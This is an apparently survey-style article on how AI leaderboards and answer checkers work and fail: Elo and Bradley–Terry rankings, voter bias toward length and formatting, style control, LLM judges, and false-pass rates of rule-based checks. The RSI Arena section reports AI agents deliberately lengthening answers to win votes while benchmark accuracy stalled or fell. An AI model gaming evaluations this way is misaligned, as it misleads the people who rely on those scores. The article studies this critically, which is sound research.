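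Daynauth and colleagues found that no method was best at everything. On the Arena data, Elo was best at predicting votes the researchers had held back, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. But Bradley–Terry's ranking matched majority preferences more often. When one model beat a second and the second beat a third, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo. Some of the majorities that the rankings contradict probably rest on few votes and could be noise. Both tests measure how well a ranking matches the votes, so they can't establish which method is closer to the truth.

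### When two votes decide first place

Even with a fixed method and schedule, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated which votes had the most influence, then removed them and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

| Data | Removals that change first place | Share of total |
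|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another GPT-4 version. Unexpected results like these have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit, just as they do on an Elo rating.

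Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, so removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Their result mainly means that the top two models were nearly tied. The basketball figures suggest that this sensitivity is normal whenever the leaders are close, not just in votes about chatbots. MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, but it also includes only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

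Confidence intervals are the usual remedy for near-ties. Haghtalab and colleagues note that Arena now displays models as tied when their intervals overlap. This is better than giving every model its own rank, but the tied groups can be fragile too. On some leaderboards, Huang and colleagues found that removing a small share of votes could turn a sole leader into one of several models tied for first.

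### Near-copies and private testing

In Xing's example, A would rank first without C, because A beats B 60 to 40. Adding C puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. More copies of C increase B's lead. With 100 votes on every pair and k copies of C, A has 60 + 60k wins and B has 40 + 88k. B trails by 20 wins without C, leads by 8 with one copy and leads by 64 with three.

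Developers often release several versions of a model at about the same time, so near-copies are common on leaderboards. Fleisig and colleagues measured how much these could change rankings by adding simulated copies to a set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they added ten copies of the rival whose presence helped it most, so the results are worst cases. Models typically gained one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

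They also tested for the effect among existing models. Including or excluding a whole family of models moved others by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this movement.

The simplest remedy is to limit how many similar models can enter at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by models near the top of the ranking. This cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. Maximal lotteries are another remedy, though they give a probability for each model instead of a full ranking.

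A developer with many versions of a model can also test them all and publish only the best. According to Huang and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, criticised Arena for letting large developers do this through private testing. The paper also objected to uneven sampling of models and to the unannounced removal of some of them. Arena published a reply, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated.

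Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each in 1,000 comparisons with opponents of about the same strength. Each score then has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 17 points too high, equivalent to a win rate of 52.4% against an equal. This small advantage could move the model up several places where many models have similar scores. A developer who tests only one version doesn't get this advantage.

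Calculating the published score only from votes cast after the developer has chosen a version would remove this advantage. But if the versions really differ in how much voters like them, the best one's high score would accurately measure votes, and the developer would still have selected for whatever voters reward, which may be something other than correct answers.

### One ranking for different users

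All these calculations pool the votes of people who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared the overall Arena ranking with separate rankings for 115 users who each voted at least 25 times. The mean rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

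The figures probably exaggerate how much users disagree. The average user submitted 59 different prompts, and with 20 models in the data, each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. Individual rankings based on so few votes would differ from the overall one even if everyone had the same preferences. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also suggests a problem with the estimates, because both figures come from the same votes. When a model wins all of its few comparisons, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit pushes its score toward infinity, while Elo raises it by a limited amount after each win.

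Some of the disagreement seems to be real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' individual Elo scores from their topics and writing style with 35% less error than assuming everyone matched the average. They tested this on only 18 users.

The choice of prompts has a clearer effect. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena judgements from 2025 by topic and ranked the models on each one. For topics such as home maintenance, the ranking correlated with the overall one at more than 0.93. For data processing and analysis, the correlation was 0.60. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing and analysis, but none was in the overall top 20. About 30% of all prompts concerned programming and AI, so the overall ranking partly reflects the interests of Arena's users.

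Jung and colleagues address this with an interface that lets people choose topics, set their weights and see the resulting ranking. Someone choosing a model for a school could leave out programming and give more weight to science and history. However, each topic has fewer votes, so its ranking is noisier.

Separate rankings require knowing which votes belong together, and pooled results don't contain that information. Haghtalab and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary groups of voters and six models, a to f. In the first group, 60% rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, opinions are more varied and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The two groups produce the same percentages for every pair, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives both the order a, b, c, d, e, f. Everyone in the second group will find their favourite among the top three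 models, but 40% of the first group will find only the three they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a single ranking that protects such minorities. For every k, at most 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside the top k to all k models inside it. In the first group, 40% of people prefer f to each of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the top three fail the test. In theory, their practical methods meet only a looser version of this standard, but they did better in simulations based on Arena data. In some of those simulations, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four or top five. The researchers' methods have to choose several comparisons for each user as voting proceeds, so a leaderboard can't apply them to votes it has already collected.

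Rankings by user group work well when users differ in taste, for example in whether they prefer short or detailed answers, but less well when one group is mistaken. If 40% of voters consistently prefer 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, a ranking that represents them fairly will put a model that gives this wrong answer near the top.

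## Errors that voters share, and how far rankings stray from the truth

A bias that most voters share can reverse the order of two models without producing a cycle. Suppose voters would prefer model A to model B by 0.3 in log-odds, or 57% of the time, if they judged only accuracy. But B writes longer answers, and the voters' preference for length adds 0.5 to its log-odds. B then leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of the votes.

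More votes make this wrong order look more certain. With 100 votes, the 95% interval for B's win rate runs from about 45% to 65%, and a careful analyst would call the models tied. With 10,000 votes, it runs from about 54% to 56%, and the analyst would rank B first even though it is the less accurate model.

### Length and formatting

Compar:IA is a website run by the French government where people compare chatbots as they do on Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its votes. They estimated how the odds of winning change with several features of an answer, after accounting for the other features and for which models wrote the two answers. Each figure below is for a one-standard-deviation difference between the answers.

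| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Win rate in an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |

Each effect is small, but a few points can matter a lot where many models have nearly equal scores. The features also tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects uncertain. For bold text considered alone, the figure was 27%.

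The link between bold text and winning was 15.8% when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% when they had asked at least two. This doesn't show that longer conversations reduce the bias, because people who keep asking questions may read more closely or have different needs.

The effect of length also depends on the question and the voter. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Longer answers did better overall, but the effect was less than half as large when the user wanted a simple fact. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions, and found no significant effect of length.

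### Citations, confidence and agreement

Voters seem to reward citations even when the cited pages don't support the answer. Miroyan and colleagues used an LLM to compare claims with the web pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. In a Bradley–Terry fit that included the number of citations of each kind, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

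The researchers in Hou and colleagues' data, who had access to the cited papers, were less impressed by large numbers of citations. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider spread of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. These results don't directly contradict *Search Arena*, because Hou and colleagues held the spread of sources constant, which means the extra citations were largely repeats of the same few papers.

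In 2024, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had LLMs write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. This bias is awkward to correct because voters who overlook a false statement may sincerely believe they are voting for the more accurate answer.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that answers were also more likely to win if they matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a mistake to one that corrected it. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence that these biases exist than of how large they are today.

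Telling voters what to judge may reduce a bias without removing it. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) told 47 people they were ranking AI-generated faces, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Both groups tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, but the tendency was weaker in the group judging image quality.

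The researchers used these rankings to simulate an Elo contest between attractive AI faces and less attractive real ones. Among people asked about quality, the AI faces led by 117 points, equivalent to a 66% win rate. When the real faces were more attractive, the two sides were almost level. The gap in attractiveness was much smaller in the second contest, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But if real photographs are at least as realistic as generated ones, as Mannering and colleagues assume, the first ranking is clearly wrong.

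### What style control can and can't remove

Leaderboards can correct for some of these biases with style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in 2024. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ_1 z_1 + … + γ_k z_k))).

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and γ is the weight that voters give to that feature. The original version used length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length,

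z = (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B),

which the analyst then rescales so that its standard deviation is 1. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, but for much more between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33.

The fit can separate γ from the models' scores because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to do better against the same opponents with their longer answers, the fit attributes the difference to length. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect adjustment would remove B's bonus of 0.5 and leave A ahead by 0.3.

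Style control can change a leaderboard considerably. When Li and colleagues first applied it, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

However, the formula corrects only for features that someone has measured. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emoji and positive or negative sentiment. The formula still has no term for a false statement in a neutral tone or a citation to an irrelevant page.

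A more basic problem is that a feature can be both a source of bias and a sign of quality. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If voters choose such answers because they are better, the fit may still attribute part of the result to length. The adjustment then penalises a model for something that makes its answers more accurate. We can't determine how often this happens from the votes alone, but an experiment could measure it by varying the presentation of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

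Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control brings Compar:IA's ranking closer to results on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They compared the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and covers 38 of the models. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment also slightly lowered the correlation on six individual benchmarks. All seven decreases from the formatting adjustment could be noise, but they are no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures capability better. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right, since readers can at least see from a large gap between them that a model's position depends on style.

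Style control also leaves individual votes unchanged. It can lower the score of a model that wins because its answers are longer, but it can't show which of that model's wins were mistakes.

### Votes on answers with known errors

Researchers can measure how often voters choose the wrong answer only if they already know which answer in each pair is more accurate. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports such a test on pairs of long factual answers, with altered facts in one answer of each pair. Three people judged all the pairs and declared a tie 18% of the time. When they chose, they picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time. That works out to about 63 right verdicts, 19 wrong ones and 18 ties in every 100.

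The two answers in each pair came from the same model and had a similar style, so voters probably reached many of their wrong verdicts because they overlooked the altered facts. A difference in style could make voters more or less accurate, depending on which answer it favoured.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rate from a much smaller sample. People's preferences agreed with a correctness score in 41 of 57 comparisons (72%), and people called another 39 comparisons ties. An LLM produced the correctness score, so some of the disagreements may be the LLM's mistakes.

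People may also notice an error but consider it less serious than poor writing. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and LLMs. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

### Model judges against five answer keys

A ranking can be fairly accurate even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark by accuracy, then tried to recover that order from pairwise comparisons.

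The voters in this study were LLMs. Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out their answers. The main judge, gpt-oss-20b, received a question and two models' responses, without the correct answer, and chose the response it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the judge's choices and counted how many pairs of models the scores ranked in the wrong order.

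| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 6% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 20% |

For the 12 models on MMLU-Pro, 6% is 4 of the 66 pairs. The models on each list had to differ in accuracy by at least one percentage point, which makes them a little easier to rank. Without that requirement, the GSM8K list grew to 41 models and the rank correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

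The judge, gpt-oss-20b, answered only 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly on its own, yet it put 80% of the model pairs in the right order when it compared their answers. When it graded each answer separately as correct or incorrect, it got 38% of the pairs wrong. A judge that doesn't know the answer may still be able to tell which of two answers is more plausible.

This doesn't work with every weak judge, though. Based on the rank correlations that Remeli and Hardt report, about 42% of SimpleQA pairs were in the wrong order with phi-4 as the judge and about 38% with gemma-3-27b-it, compared with 50% for a random order. With o3, which answered 59% of the questions correctly, the figure was only about 9%.

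Remeli and Hardt also separated the comparisons by whether correctness could decide them. In nearly 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Using only discriminative pairs, in which exactly one answer was right, reduced the share of models in the wrong order from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. This restriction didn't help on SimpleQA or GPQA Diamond, possibly because too few pairs remained.

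More surprisingly, the judge still put about 84% of model pairs in the right order on average when using only comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Part of the reason was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model gives its answer and then keeps repeating itself or invents further questions. Weaker models did this more often, so a judge that penalised echo tended to favour the more accurate model even in these comparisons.

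To test whether echo affected the verdicts, researchers added it to one answer in each of 500 pairs and asked o3 to judge. The first answer's chance of winning fell from 65% to 29% when it had echo and rose to 81% when its opponent had it. Echo had no clear effect on discriminative pairs, but that test used only 108 pairs. The judge seems to have relied on correctness when it could and on appearance otherwise.

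Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own family of models made little difference to the rankings. The judge could still have been biased, because a bias changes the order only if it favours the less accurate model enough to outweigh the difference in accuracy. In this collection, the less accurate models often looked worse too.

That may not be true elsewhere. The study had no human voters, and the judge was instructed to assess correctness specifically, while visitors to a leaderboard can choose an answer for any reason. People and LLMs also have different biases. Hou and colleagues found that judges based on Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers to scientific questions, while length made no significant difference to researchers' preferences on the same questions.

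Remeli and Hardt had to use questions with answer keys, so their results don't establish how well votes track correctness in open-ended answers. There is some contrary evidence, at least in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to descriptions of clinical cases were systematically longer. Answers that did better on safety-critical criteria also tended to have lower Bradley–Terry scores.

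The study also didn't test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons. Echo is a useful clue to accuracy only while inaccurate models are prone to it. A developer could train a weak model to stop after its answer, which would improve its ranking without making it more accurate.

### Human votes on ten closely related models

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human voters to compare models that were much more alike. Ten AI agents, which are LLM systems that carry out long tasks on their own, each started with the same NVIDIA base model. Each agent had six days and up to 1,000 hours of processor time to turn it into a useful assistant, and chose its own training data and methods. People then compared the ten resulting models at a conference and online, without knowing which was which.

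The researchers also tested the models on 20 benchmarks. They measured how far each model had moved from the base model's score towards that of the assistant NVIDIA had trained from the same base, as a percentage of the distance between the two. A model's benchmark progress is the median of this percentage over 12 benchmarks. The best of the ten models, which GPT-6 Astra had trained, reached 76%.

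Benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, so people broadly preferred the more capable models. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten models, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.9. Controlling the ratings for style barely changed the correlation (0.72).

The benchmarks varied widely in how well they matched the votes. The correlation with human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench, on which an LLM grades chat answers, but only 0.10 for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with definite answers. The model with the highest AIME score solved 66.7% of the problems but placed eighth of ten in the human ratings.

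That model may have deserved its low rating from ordinary users even though it solves competition problems, so the rating doesn't necessarily mean that voters failed to recognise correct answers. The model had learned to reason at great length before answering, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the whole length limit, so the website had to ask it for a final answer. Users' prompts also differed from the benchmark's questions, and only 12% of them concerned mathematics.

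The evidence that voters prefer longer answers is clearer. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the two answers differed in length. The share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These figures don't account for which models wrote the answers, so they partly reflect the weakest models often giving very short ones. The lowest-rated model, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained, gave answers with a median of only 61 tokens, many of them probably too short to be useful.

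Style control narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten ratings from 365 points to 208. It also removed the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's assistant had over the Astra-trained model. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 91 points from the adjustment but stayed last.

### What happened when agents trained on the votes

In a second stage, each agent received the comparisons that involved its own model (213 to 276 per agent) and had three more days to improve the model. The researchers then held a new round of voting. They measured each model's style-adjusted rating relative to NVIDIA's assistant, which took part unchanged in both rounds.

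Eight of the ten models improved on this measure, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Benchmark progress hardly changed, with a median gain of 2 percentage points. The models that gained most with voters weren't generally those that gained most on benchmarks, as the two changes had a rank correlation of −0.19. Two of the largest rating gains illustrate this:

| Agent that trained the model | Change in style-adjusted rating | Change in benchmark progress |
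|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 points | +4 percentage points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 points | −18 percentage points |

The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The earlier answers were so short that the agent had probably fixed a real fault. The MiniMax-trained model's benchmark scores fell mostly because many of its answers no longer ended with the line that the scoring programs needed. The model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

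Some agents deliberately aimed for longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to make its replies longer. Another chose between versions of its model using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did. But length can't explain all the gains. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the Astra-trained model kept its position with shorter answers.

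The correlation of −0.19 is imprecise because, with ten models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.5 could easily produce it. The agents also had extra time and computing power in the second stage, and no group trained for three more days without the votes, so the experiment can't isolate what the votes contributed. It does show that a model can become much more popular with voters while its benchmark results barely change or get worse, and that style control doesn't prevent this.

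### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

Remeli and Hardt's results are compatible with *RSI Arena*'s, though they look much more favourable to pairwise comparisons. A ranking averages thousands of verdicts, so it can be accurate even if each verdict is unreliable.

A simple calculation shows how. Let a_A and a_B be the shares of questions that models A and B answer correctly. Voters choose the correct answer with probability q when exactly one is correct, and toss a coin otherwise. A's expected share of the votes is then

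1/2 + (q − 1/2)(a_A − a_B).

If A is right on 70% of questions, B is right on 60% and q is 0.7, A should win 52% of the votes. After 10,000 votes on different questions, A is almost certain to be ahead, which is the correct order. But if the two models' mistakes are independent, 46% of those votes are on discriminative pairs and voters get 30% of these wrong, so nearly 1,400 votes go to a wrong answer over a right one.

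A small shared bias can reverse this result. Suppose voters like B's longer answers and choose B on 55% of the pairs where correctness can't decide. Those make up 54% of all pairs, so A loses 2.7 percentage points and ends up with 49.3% of the votes. B now ranks first, even though it is ten points less accurate. The bias would have to be larger if voters were more accurate. If they chose the correct answer on 95% of discriminative pairs, B would need to win more than 58% of the other pairs to overtake A.

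The bias can also help A if the more accurate model writes the more attractive answers, because choosing by appearance then moves the ranking towards the truth. This is roughly what happened with echo in Remeli and Hardt's data. Their models also ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest of 2025, so many pairs differed widely in accuracy. The models in *RSI Arena* all came from the same base, and their answers differed greatly in length, so style could affect the order more.

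Averaging votes helps much less when developers use them to train a reward model, because most pairs of answers have only one vote. The reward model can still learn from many similar pairs that correct answers win more often, provided voters' mistakes are random. But if voters consistently favour longer or more confident answers, it learns to reward length and confidence, and training a language model on its scores can make this bias worse.

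A leaderboard compares different models, and it can reflect a difference in their average accuracy even when many verdicts are wrong. RLHF instead compares answers from the same LLM to the same prompt. If the reward model has learned to score 398 above 408 as the answer to 17 × 24, it doesn't help that the voters' leaderboard ranks the right model first.

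## What a reference check does and where it errs

A reference check compares answers with an outside standard, which votes lack. Someone still has to decide what the reference is, how the program finds the answer in a response, and which ways of writing an answer count as equal. A mistake in any of these decisions can produce a wrong verdict.

### One answer, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example from school probability. Each of seven islands independently has treasure with probability 1/5, and the problem is to find the probability that exactly four have treasure. The answer key has 448/15625. A model's final answer is 0.028672, which is the same number.

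A typical check handles this answer in three steps.

1. **Extract.** The program looks for the final answer among all the other numbers in the text. The instructions usually tell the model to put it in a set place, such as a box made with a typesetting command. Here the program finds "0.028672".
2. **Normalise.** The program removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs or a closing full stop. This answer has none, so it stays the same.
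3. **Compare.** The program tests the result against the key and returns pass or fail. If it compares the two character by character, "0.028672" doesn't match "448/15625" and the answer fails. If it converts both to numbers first, they match and the answer passes.

The answer is right in both cases, so the character-by-character version has produced a false fail.

The set format matters because it separates the final answer from numbers that appear earlier in the reasoning (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Without it, a program has to guess which number is the final answer. For example, 17 × 24 is 408, but a check that reads the last number in each response would fail "The product is 408, a little over 400" and pass "The product is 398, not 408". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and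 Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

A deterministic check gives repeatable verdicts, but they aren't necessarily correct. If it wrongly rejects 0.028672 once, it will do so every time, so running it again adds no information.

### What different checks establish

Most checks follow the same pattern but differ in how they compare an answer with the reference.

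| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical tolerance | The number lies within a set distance of the key | Whether the remaining difference matters |
| Symbolic equivalence | Two expressions are algebraically equal, as x(x + 1) and x² + x are | Whether the question asked for a particular form |
| Unit tests | A program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | How it behaves on all other inputs |
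| Format and constraint rules | The answer obeys a stated rule, such as a limit of 100 words | Whether its content is right |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof follows, so the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement matches the original problem |

A tolerance can be right for one question and wrong for another. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited a check that allows a relative difference of 0.01%. The check rejects 409 when the key is 408, a difference of about 0.25%, but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000, a difference of exactly 0.01%. In Xin's tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. A 0.01% tolerance may suit a physical measurement, but an answer to a counting problem is wrong if it is off by one.

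Proof checkers are the strictest of these programs, and their weak point is the translation into formal language. If someone translates a hard theorem into a formal statement that is trivially true, a valid proof of that statement does not prove the theorem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks for the proof checker Lean that reported 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them by mechanical proof. Some statements were empty and others were impossible to prove.

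An LLM can also grade an answer by comparing it with the key. It handles unexpected wording better, but it isn't a reference check in the sense used here. LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, so the same answer can pass once and fail the next time. Developers can turn the randomness off, but the verdict still depends on the model's judgement instead of an explicit rule, and a model in training can learn to write text that the grader wrongly accepts. A reward model is even less like a reference check because it scores an answer without a key.

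### How often rule-based checks err

A check's false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-fail rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Many papers instead report recall, the share of right answers accepted, so a recall of 86% means a false-fail rate of 14%. They also report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision doesn't convert directly into a false-pass rate because it also depends on the share of all answers that are right.

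Rule-based checks for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checks on a strong model's answers to questions from four mathematical datasets. Precision was above 99% for all three, but average recall was only 86%. Recall fell to 78% on the dataset with the hardest problems and below 60% on general science questions, where answers vary more in form. For example, a rule that can't convert units will reject "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". GPT-4o labelled the answers right or wrong for this study, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

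Many false fails have trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. The four checks in the audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two configurations of one widely used library, Math-Verify, gave different verdicts on half of them. In the library's default configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop or a new line after the answer. These percentages don't estimate error rates in practice, because real models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. But two papers that configure the check differently can report different scores for the same answers.

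The check with the 0.01% tolerance also crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites, although it accepted every one for which it returned a result. If the surrounding program scores a crash as zero, a correct answer loses credit just as it would from a false fail.

*TinyV* (2025) traces false fails, the correct answers that a check rejects, mainly to ordinary language in the answer or the key. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the roughly 226,000 rejected answers audited in *TinyV* were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistakes, which can be much higher than the false-fail rate, the share of correct answers that are rejected. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a check rejects 10% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones. It rejects 8 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 8 of its 28 rejections (29%) are mistakes, even though its false-fail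 rate is 10%.

Unit tests often err in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass if no test exercises its fault. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and measured success fell by up to 29%. In another, an automated attacker looked for patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The attacker was searching for weaknesses, so ordinary wrong patches would pass less often.

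Stricter tests can replace false passes with false fails. When LLMs wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check tends toward false passes or false fails depends more on what it tests and who wrote it than on whether it's a rule or a model.

### Rules, model graders and reward models compared

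*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) compared all three kinds of grader on the same 750 answers to motivate a training method that combines rules with a reward model. Three LLMs each answered 250 mathematics problems. Half of the problems were chosen because they had complicated answer formats that often cause false fails, and the other half because a small LLM solved them less than 5% of the time.

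The researchers counted an answer as accepted by the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, if its score reached a chosen threshold. The false-fail rates below are 100% minus the recall they report.

| Grader | False fails | False passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward, from the training library verl | 89.9% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| Rule: math_verify, from verl | 31.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Rule: the Math-Verify library's own functions | 61.4% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
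| Model grader: general-verifier | 50.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 8.3% | 46.4% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 15.8% | 33.5% | 72.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 76.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 37.6% | 18.1% | 78.5% |

The results depended heavily on the choice of rule. The first check rejected nine out of ten right answers, while verl's math_verify rejected about a third and accepted no wrong ones. The Math-Verify library's own functions failed on mismatches such as an answer written as a list when the key had a set.

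Raising the reward model's threshold reduced its false passes but increased its false fails. At threshold 7, it did worse than verl's math_verify on both measures, and so did the model grader. The reward model recognised more right answers than math_verify only at thresholds where it also accepted at least 23.9% of wrong ones.

These rates are not typical of easier questions, and they depend on the answers being graded as well as on the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.

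A model grader can also reject more right answers than a rule-based check does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that, on 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based check rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM grader rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Since at least 81 of the 500 answers were right, at most 419 were wrong, so the LLM grader must have accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers.

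### When errors preserve the order and when they reverse it

A check can be quite inaccurate and still rank models correctly, as long as it treats them all alike. Let c be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, f the false-fail rate and p the false-pass rate. The model passes on right answers that the check accepts and on wrong answers that it fails to reject, so its expected score is

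c(1 − f) + (1 − c)p = p + (1 − f − p)c.

Gupta and Joshi give this formula for errors that depend only on whether an answer is right. If f is 10% and p is 2%, a model with 70% accuracy scores 63.6% and one with 65% accuracy scores 59.2%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.4, but the order stays the same, as it does whenever f and p add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, every model has the same expected score, and if they add up to more, the less accurate model has the higher expected score.

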